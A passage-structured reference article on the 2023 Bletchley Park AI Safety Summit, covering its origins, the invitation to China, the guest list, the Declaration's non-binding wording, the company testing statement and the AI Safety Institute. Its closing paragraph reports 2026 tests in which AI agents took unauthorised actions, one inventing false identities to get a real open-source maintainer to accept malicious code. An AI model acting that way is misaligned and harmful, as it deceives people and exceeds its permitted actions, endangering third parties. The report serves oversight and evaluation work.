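# The 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the Bletchley Declaration

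## Why Britain called the summit and whom it invited

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers ran some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement without legal force. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new AI models before release. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

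### From ChatGPT to the June announcement

Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for a few weeks when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users. British policy at the time was for existing regulators to oversee AI with a light touch, each in its own field. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how that arrangement came under strain. It had developed around software with a single task, such as choosing posts for a social-media feed, whereas ChatGPT could attempt a wide range of intellectual work. In a white paper of March 2023, the government acknowledged the difficulty but judged it too early to regulate such general models. It also provided £100 million for a taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" for Britain in the technology and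 encourage its adoption.

Pressure for something stronger came largely from people who worked on AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it, having just left Google to talk freely about the dangers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

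Those three executives met Sunak the same month. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how severe the risk to human existence was and argued that Britain could lead a summit on the international governance of AI. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had similarly proposed a London summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019, but no government had taken it up in time. Companies whose products the 2023 summit would examine had therefore helped to suggest it, which gives some support to later complaints about their influence.

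Sunak announced the summit in June, after agreeing it with President Joe Biden, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). He wanted Britain to become "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The government refocused its taskforce on safety, put Hogarth in charge of it and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth had already written against the race to build AI with general, human-like abilities, and thought regulation might be warranted.

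In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak objected that only the developers were testing the most advanced models and said nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", but he declined to "rush to regulate". A summit suited that position. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain had neither Washington's direct influence over the AI industry nor a market with the pull of the EU's, but it could call a meeting without them.

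### Frontier AI

The summit's subject was "frontier AI", and the phrase "frontier AI regulation" had come into common use only that year. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the history above, had written with others in 2023 about regulating models whose capabilities might threaten public safety, for instance by assisting cyber-attacks or biological attacks.

The argument for singling out these models is that few organisations can afford to train them. Developers had been making models more capable largely by training them with more computing power, and the amount was growing about fourfold a year. A government worried about the most capable models can therefore watch a handful of developers and leave the rest of the industry alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the number at five to ten companies worldwide. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4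 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, ten thousand times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, with only one to three companies in the world at many steps. Belfield acknowledges that the case for concentrating on so few companies would weaken if better algorithms cut the computing that a powerful model needs, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

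The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The government also included some narrow systems, built for a single task, that could be dangerous. Because the general definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, a model can stop qualifying when better ones appear, even if it has become no safer. The government focused on the risks of people misusing these systems or losing control of them. It left bias, disinformation and job losses mainly to other forums.

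Ritchie and colleagues record criticisms that the frontier approach would centralise power and that it would spend effort on speculative threats to national security. But the developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft adopted the term, calling their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum.

### Five objectives and two days

On 4 September the UK government published what it wanted from the summit:

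1. a common view of the dangers of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
2. a process for continued international work on frontier AI safety, in support of national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. subjects for joint research, such as how to evaluate what a model can do, and new standards;
5. a demonstration that safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good.

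None of these required a treaty or a new law. Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussing them that week with other governments and some of the AI companies.

The first day's format was broader than the second's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), published on 16 October, listed eight roundtables for delegates on 1 November. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of building frontier AI into society, including election disruption and bias. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Each roundtable mixed people from different professions, but everyone came by invitation, and the government offered the public only a livestream of the keynote speeches.

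On 2 November Sunak met what the programme calls "a small group of governments, companies and experts". The UK government says representatives of civil society also took part in the leaders' discussions. The agreement on testing came out of that meeting. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a parallel meeting with her foreign counterparts.

### The invitation to China

The invitation to China caused Sunak the most trouble. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed it in September, a week after the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied the allegation. HuffPost UK reported Cleverly's argument that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. Some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify China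 as a threat, while The Independent reported that several senior Conservative MPs had urged Sunak to invite it.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him the week before the summit and asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing's attitude to AI was fundamentally different from the West's because it saw the technology as "a means of state control" (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). She reminded him that in 2020 Britain had decided, partly for such reasons, to strip equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. She also wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at the summit, as quoted in the subheading of HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023)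 reported that critics also compared the government's stance to appeasement.

Sunak defended inviting China in his Royal Society speech, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. According to Ritchie and colleagues, his team believed any agreement would mean far less without China's support. In an article quoted by PoliticsHome, Clifford said he wanted "a truly global conversation" that included countries with which Britain had profound differences. The organisers were unsure whether China would accept, but it did and sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology.

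Wu spoke at the opening session alongside Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Reuters reported that he told delegates China was willing to talk to all sides about AI safety and to contribute to an international framework for governing AI. He also said that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI". RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that he called for a system of testing and assessment. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have a larger part in global AI governance.

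Wu's remarks contained a grievance as well as an offer. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, two weeks before the summit. In an interview for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security interpreted Wu's words on the right to develop AI as a reference to those restrictions. Drexel also noted that Wu had defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China.

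China agreed to the Declaration that day but had no part in the next day's statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the Declaration are not on that list, including China, India and Brazil. None of the ten participating companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list.

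Belfield sees this as a pattern for the whole summit series, which he describes as having "twin tracks". The large track includes China and is for sharing information and building a common understanding. The small one consists of American allies (loosely speaking, since Singapore has no defence treaty with Washington), who can work out more detailed agreements. This arrangement partly answers Truss's objection, because the Declaration gave China no binding obligation to break and the practical dealings with companies went ahead without China. But a testing plan without China or its companies does not show other governments what Chinese models can do, and Sunak had justified inviting China by its importance as a developer.

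Opinions differed on whether the wider track would produce results. Drexel thought it a mistake to conclude that the United States and China were coming together on AI, given what he called something close to an American economic war on China. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that bad relations need not prevent narrow cooperation. He cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together during the Cold War. In British politics, the row subsided. Gill judged the following week, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* for the Institute for Government, that Sunak appeared to have got through it.

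### The guest list and its critics

Another dispute was over who had not been invited. On 30 October the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, released an open letter to Sunak, coordinated with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations, individual experts and campaigners signed it, including the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

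They complained mainly that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". They described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited" and the summit as "a closed door event". They also wrote that it was too concerned with remote dangers from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, added that unions had been "denied proper representation".

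Some weeks earlier, the government's introduction to the summit had set a limit of around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. Verdict reported that Clifford, on social media, cited the size of the venue. Neither reason fully accounts for who was left out. About 150 people attended in the end, and although some of the difference may come from how officials counted delegations, a few union representatives would not have changed the character of the event.

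There were preparatory meetings for everyone else. The Alan Turing Institute held one on 11 October, the British Academy on 12 October, the trade association techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) reports 24 events in total, involving hundreds of people and organisations, and says ministers attended most of them. Participants discussed deepfakes, discrimination and jobs as well as frontier risks. They also saw a need for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI. The summit commissioned such a scientific report, though the government may well have had the idea already.

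The partner events were a limited substitute for a seat at Bletchley. The British Academy described its event as a private roundtable. The government had fixed its five objectives before any of the four partner events took place, and it published the programme on 16 October, before two of them. Campaigners did have an earlier hearing, because Donelan met civil society groups in the week before the objectives appeared. In its summary, the government thanked businesses, academics and charities but did not mention trade unions.

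Readers can check the critics' claims against the official list of participants, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), dated 31 October. It lists organisations but not the names or number of people they sent.

| Group | Number listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Royal Society |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Tencent, techUK |
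| Governments, besides Britain's | 27 | Brazil, China, Kenya, United States |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO, United Nations |

The unions were right about their own exclusion, since none of them appears on the list. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Access Now, all human rights organisations that signed the letter, are also missing, although the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is listed.

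The government was selective in inviting civil society, but the broader charge that it excluded civil society goes too far. The list included Mozilla's foundation and the AI Now Institute, which had both signed the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI. There were fewer campaigners, though, than the heading "academia and civil society" suggests. Of the 46 entries under it, 17 are universities or parts of universities, one is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funding body, and another, Cohere for AI, was the research arm of a company on the industry list.

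Industry had fewer entries on the attendee list than academia and civil society, so the count alone does not support the complaint that large technology companies dominated the summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) did find, however, that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States and that 34 of the 40 were technology companies. The complaint is stronger for the second day, because the testing statement names ten company participants alongside the governments but no union or campaign group.

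## What the Bletchley Declaration says, and the dispute over its focus

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 1 November, the first day of the two-day summit. In about a dozen paragraphs, it covers the benefits of AI, then its everyday risks, and then the risks of frontier AI and what the countries intend to do about them.

### The text in order

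The Bletchley Declaration opens by saying that AI could improve human wellbeing, peace and prosperity. The countries affirm that it should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" from design through to use. They hope it will help with health, education, food security, clean energy and the climate, among other things.

The countries also accept that AI poses significant risks in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, where organisations already use it. Their list of issues to address includes human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human oversight, and they add that AI can generate deceptive content. They call all these issues "critically important" and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, found that every issue on the list except deceptive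 content had featured in earlier international agreements, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

The new part of the Bletchley Declaration was its paragraph on frontier AI. The countries see substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might act in ways its makers did not want. They write that these risks are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and the possibility that frontier systems will amplify disinformation. They conclude that the models' most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

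Because many of the risks cross borders, the remaining paragraphs call for international cooperation through existing forums and future summits. The countries also support helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The declaration says that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet by testing and evaluating their systems, among other measures.

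The countries then set a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop its own policies in response, with more openness from developers, better testing tools and more expertise inside government. The countries also promise to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, which took firmer shape at later meetings. They end by looking forward to meeting again in 2024.

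### What the wording commits anyone to

Governments avoid certain verbs when they don't want to create legal duties. In *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, the Australian foreign ministry tells officials that "agree" denotes a treaty and that "shall" belongs in binding texts. The Declaration, which Australia endorsed, uses neither word.

The strongest verb in the Declaration is "resolve", which occurs four times. The countries resolve to work together, to intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks, to support the research network, and to keep up a global dialogue and continue research. What they come closest to promising is therefore talk and study. "Affirm" is weaker, because a government that affirms the urgency of a problem states a belief but doesn't commit to act. With "recognise", "note" and "welcome", the countries do little more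 than acknowledge something, and "encourage" is a request to someone else.

Qualifiers loosen the text further. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. On frontier risks, the countries resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They attach no condition to identifying and understanding the risks, but each government can judge whether action is appropriate. They also twice allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", once on how to classify risks and once on policy. China and the EU could both accept the Declaration without changing their approaches to AI regulation. China already required providers of public AI services to keep out content that the state forbids, while the EU was negotiating a law centred on safety and fundamental rights.

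The Declaration's wording on developers' transparency requires little. The countries "encourage all relevant actors" to be open and accountable, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they plan to track and reduce harmful capabilities. Neither an AI company that published nothing nor its home government would have breached the Declaration, because companies were not parties to it and governments had undertaken only to encourage them. Even a company that wished to comply could decide whether it was a "relevant" actor and how much openness suited its context. The wording covers plans rather than results and gives no date for publishing them.

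Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave MPs a stronger version on 9 November, saying that the countries themselves had "agreed to measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). By comparison, the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal five weeks after the summit, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish information about their training data, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. A company that disclosed nothing about its data would therefore be in breach.

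The Declaration also sets no level of capability or computing power that triggers a duty, and it provides for no bans, deadlines, inspectors or penalties. It does not mention extinction, although the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about it five months earlier. It does not mention military use either. The Chair's Summary notes military AI as a further risk that was not a main subject on either day, and points to a separate summit on it that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February 2023.

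The Declaration is therefore a political commitment. O'Keeffe (2023), writing for lawyers in *The Bletchley Declaration*, said it lacks real "legislative teeth". Such texts may still carry "significant moral or political weight", according to the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), warns that firms may ignore voluntary guidelines under commercial pressure, but also describes how lawmakers turned some of them into binding rules in the AI Act.

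Australia's endorsement is a small sign that the declaration carried political weight. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia at Bletchley, had written a newspaper article in June 2023 dismissing concerns about catastrophic risk. By November, his government had endorsed a text that described such harm as possible.

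### Twenty-eight countries and the European Union

Accounts differ on how many countries agreed to the Declaration and whether they signed it. The official text ends with a list of 29 entries, headed "The countries represented were": 28 countries, including Britain, and the EU. According to a note, "countries" includes international organisations acting within their powers.

The Bletchley Declaration has no signature block, so "agreed" or "endorsed" is more accurate than "signed". The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release issued that day, refers to countries "endorsing" the Declaration in one paragraph but has Donelan calling it "signed" in another. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers described it as "signed by 28 governments". James and Suleiman (2023) of Reuters wrote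 that Britain had agreed the text with other countries, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted their article under the title *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*.

Ritchie and colleagues report 27 countries in attendance, perhaps leaving out the host, and O'Keeffe also gives 27 but counts the EU as one of them. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

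An unusual range of countries agreed to the declaration. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists nine that belonged to none of the main existing groups working on AI (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI): China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The wording is probably vague partly because such a varied group had to agree on it.

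### What delegates discussed on the first day

The government released the Declaration before the roundtables had finished, so they cannot have shaped it. The roundtables give a better idea than the Declaration of what participants thought. The UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) contain points that officials had discussed with each chair, though readers cannot tell which delegates held which view.

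| Roundtable | Chair | One of the points recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Models such as GPT-4 make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its open release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might |
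| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Known risks already threaten democracy, human rights and equality |
| Developers | Michelle Donelan, British minister | Companies' own policies do not replace regulation |
| National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
| International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate safety research and the evaluation of models |
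| Scientists | Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | The burden of proving safety should stay with those who sell AI |

Schaake's group called the risks to democracy and rights "existential", a word that others reserved for threats to human survival. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, also used the word more broadly in a speech at the US embassy in London that day. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

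### Whether distant dangers crowded out present ones

Harris was putting diplomatically a complaint that campaigners had been making for weeks. The open letter the TUC helped coordinate gave examples of harm "in the here and now": an algorithm that fires a worker, a lender that profiles an applicant by postcode, and police who rely on discredited predictions of crime. Its signatories also objected that a handful of technology companies were gaining even more power. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse and labour rights as other priorities.

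Some critics distrusted the term "frontier AI", and the letter put "frontier" in quotation marks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, urged the government to define "AI safety" broadly enough to include self-driving car crashes and discrimination in sifting job applications. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of such terms, argues that the choice among them can affect policy agendas and how well laws work. The algorithm in Harris's example need not be near the frontier, so a summit on frontier AI could leave it out.

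The UK government's introduction to the summit had already said that bias, misinformation and mass automation were best dealt with through domestic policy and existing international processes, such as those of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. The Chair's Summary adds that dealing with frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with existing harms, and that participants wanted the same energy and urgency for both.

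That is logically true, but a division of labour works only if someone does the remaining work. In the Commons, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, who chaired the science and technology committee, pointed out that ministers had said in March they expected to legislate to require regulators to have "due regard" to the government's AI principles. The King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, had just omitted such a bill. Donelan replied that the government should not rush. A critic writing for PoliticsHome alleged that Britain and the United States were also trying to weaken the Council of Europe's planned AI treaty by excluding the private sector from it.

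*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fears of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about a summit, where ministers' time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulation as unsettled.

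*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that talk of existential risk could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. The Declaration does not fit that description, because the countries give everyday risks their own paragraph and call them urgent. There is also an argument that the two concerns support each other. Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI "doomsday", cites the point that decisions made now may limit the options available later, and favours a joined-up approach.

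The critics have a stronger case about what the countries commit to do about everyday risks. The two-part agenda is explicitly for "addressing frontier AI risk", and the research network is for frontier safety. For all other risks, the countries resolve only in general terms to cooperate through existing forums. The Declaration also covers the critics' main subjects unevenly, mentioning bias but not elections or corporate power. Delegates did discuss both of those, and the Chair's Summary mentions interference in elections and the danger of monopolies. The unions' complaint holds for job losses, which appear in neither the Declaration nor the summaries of the discussions. The only jobs the summaries mention are "newly created" ones.

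### Whether the Declaration was too weak

Other critics thought the summit had the right subject but feared that governments would do too little about it. Before the summit, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI argued for binding limits. *Taking control* proposed that governments ban the use of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train any model, except in a single international laboratory. Below that cap, developers of potentially dangerous systems would have to provide evidence that the systems were safe before building them. Miotti objected that companies' voluntary policies reversed this burden, since development could continue until a test revealed a danger, and no one had a complete list of dangers to test for.

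The proposal was drastic because it would have required companies to stop training models like those they were already selling. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had taken about twenty times as much computing as the cap would allow. It seems unlikely that 28 governments would have agreed to such a cap in two days.

Before the summit, Miotti also set out criteria for grading it. An "insufficient" result would rely on voluntary measures and let companies go on building larger systems. An "adequate" result would require everyone attending to acknowledge a risk of extinction and accept in principle that governments must limit this growth and that developers must prove very advanced systems safe. An "excellent" result would require a commitment to concrete limits. By these criteria, the Declaration is insufficient on almost every count, although the countries did agree on some common principles, which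 Miotti had feared they would not. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the same worries but graded the wording less strictly, as "maybe B+". It expressed regret that the wording did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover, and hope for later agreements "with teeth".

Delegates were willing to discuss stronger measures. Those at Teo's roundtable considered tighter restrictions on frontier development, or even a pause in parts of it, but noted that this would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from evading the rules. According to the Chair's Summary, several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe, which is close to what Miotti wanted. Participants left these ideas for the next summits,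 in South Korea and France.

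## The testing agreement with AI companies, and Sunak's conversation with Musk

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan asked the leading AI developers to set out their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which collects the policies, also lists Inflection, a late addition.

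### What the companies published beforehand

The government asked about nine areas. The most demanding was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks to monitor, whom to tell about them, and how dangerous a model must become before work on it slows or stops. Other areas included testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and checking training data. The government also published 42 practices of its own for comparison, which it said no company had to follow.

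Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had graded the first six policies against those 42 practices, in a review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Their team of 15 researchers gave a policy two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score.

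| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data (it answered only about users' data) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting, sharing information and outside audits |
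| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights and preventing misuse |

Meta's score partly reflects a disagreement about policy. Meta released its models openly, and a company that does so cannot keep the weights secret or see how everyone uses the models. None of the six companies followed the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data. All six met "conduct research to advance AI safety", which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded that practice too vaguely.

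The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, as Nate Soares and Matthew Gray noted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The institute wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans. Soares would have given every company an F, but both writers ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and Amazon and Meta lowest. Gray found many of the answers hard to tell apart. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000. The companies differed more clearly in the risks they covered. Google DeepMind discussed a model helping someone to build a bioweapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes. Soares also criticised the government for not asking for independent assessments of risk.

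The practice of publishing frontier safety policies had spread to twelve companies by December 2025, including all six in the table, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that month that an expert panel had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only a C+ or C overall, and Meta and four others a D or D-. The panel also used survey answers from companies, so its grades are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

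### What the testing statement promised

In June 2023, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). The safety testing statement of 2 November named ten companies, including these three, but its wording was no firmer.

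In the statement, which the UK government issued as chair, governments "recognise their increasing role" in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models. They "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own ability to test, and to share results with other countries where it is safe. Developers accept a responsibility to test their own models. All the participants acknowledge that it is critical to assess new models' risks before and after deployment. No company commits in the statement to giving a government a model before release.

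The British government described the outcome more strongly. In the Chair's Summary, published the same day, it wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. It added that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and it welcomed their commitments to let the new British institute test models before deployment. In a press release from the UK Government (2023), Sunak called the result "a historic agreement". The AI Security Institute's later *First AI Safety Summit* describes leaders and companies as agreeing only on "the importance of testing".

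The companies may have given private assurances that went further than the statement. If so, neither they nor the government published the terms, so outsiders had no text to judge a company's conduct against.

The statement left several practical questions open:

- **Which models.** The statement refers to "the next generation" without defining it. The gap matters because companies can disagree about what counts. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune (2025).
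- **How early.** Testers who receive a model days before launch have little time to find a problem, and the developer has little time to fix it.
- **With what access.** Someone using the public version of a model can miss abilities that its safeguards hide. Testers learn more if they can also try it with the safeguards off.
- **Who may stop a release.** No government gained the power to delay a model. A company could let officials test it, receive alarming results and release it anyway.

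Governments accepted a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", a phrase that mattered particularly to Britain because American companies develop most frontier models. The statement preserves governments' responsibilities wherever a model is used, but gives them no way to obtain the model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, raised the general weakness in a comment included in the British government's own press release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

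The most far-reaching idea that participants left for later summits was proof of safety before deployment, possibly in the form of "gates" that a model would have to pass as its capabilities grew. Participants also suggested that governments test models early in training, or set limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. Another proposal was to give AI in critical infrastructure an infallible off-switch.

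### The AI Safety Institute and its access to models

Britain's contribution to the plan was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak had announced on 26 October and launched on 2 November. The institute was a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to set up ways to test the powerful models expected in 2024, including open-source ones, before their launch. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of losing control of AI completely. The government also promised it priority access to a £300 million network of supercomputers.

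*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the UK AI Safety Institute's funding at about £100 million until 2030, against $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024/25. The UK institute could therefore hire good researchers, but it had no regulatory powers and relied on companies' cooperation. The paper also reports a concern that close relations with industry could affect such institutes' impartiality.

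Doubts about that cooperation arose within six months. According to a Center for AI Safety summary, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. Some people in the field had heard privately that other companies were sharing models too, but nobody published details. If Politico was right, the companies had fallen short of what Sunak said they had agreed, but they had not broken any promise in the testing statement.

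AISI and the American institute published the first pre-deployment tests in November 2024, a year after the summit. Their joint evaluation covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before Anthropic launched it in October. They published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both evaluations covered biological and cyber capabilities, among other things, and both companies gave the governments early access without a law requiring it.

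In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous year, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on security risks, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change dropped part of the remit Sunak's government had announced at Bletchley.

Some cooperation became much closer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Google DeepMind, the company that Politico had credited with giving early access, cooperated less on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025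 without giving it to AISI first. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its safety pledges. Fortune reported that they wanted Google to define "deployment" as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable.

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026 showed that outside testers can learn a lot from a model, but also that the testing can be risky. AISI had given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

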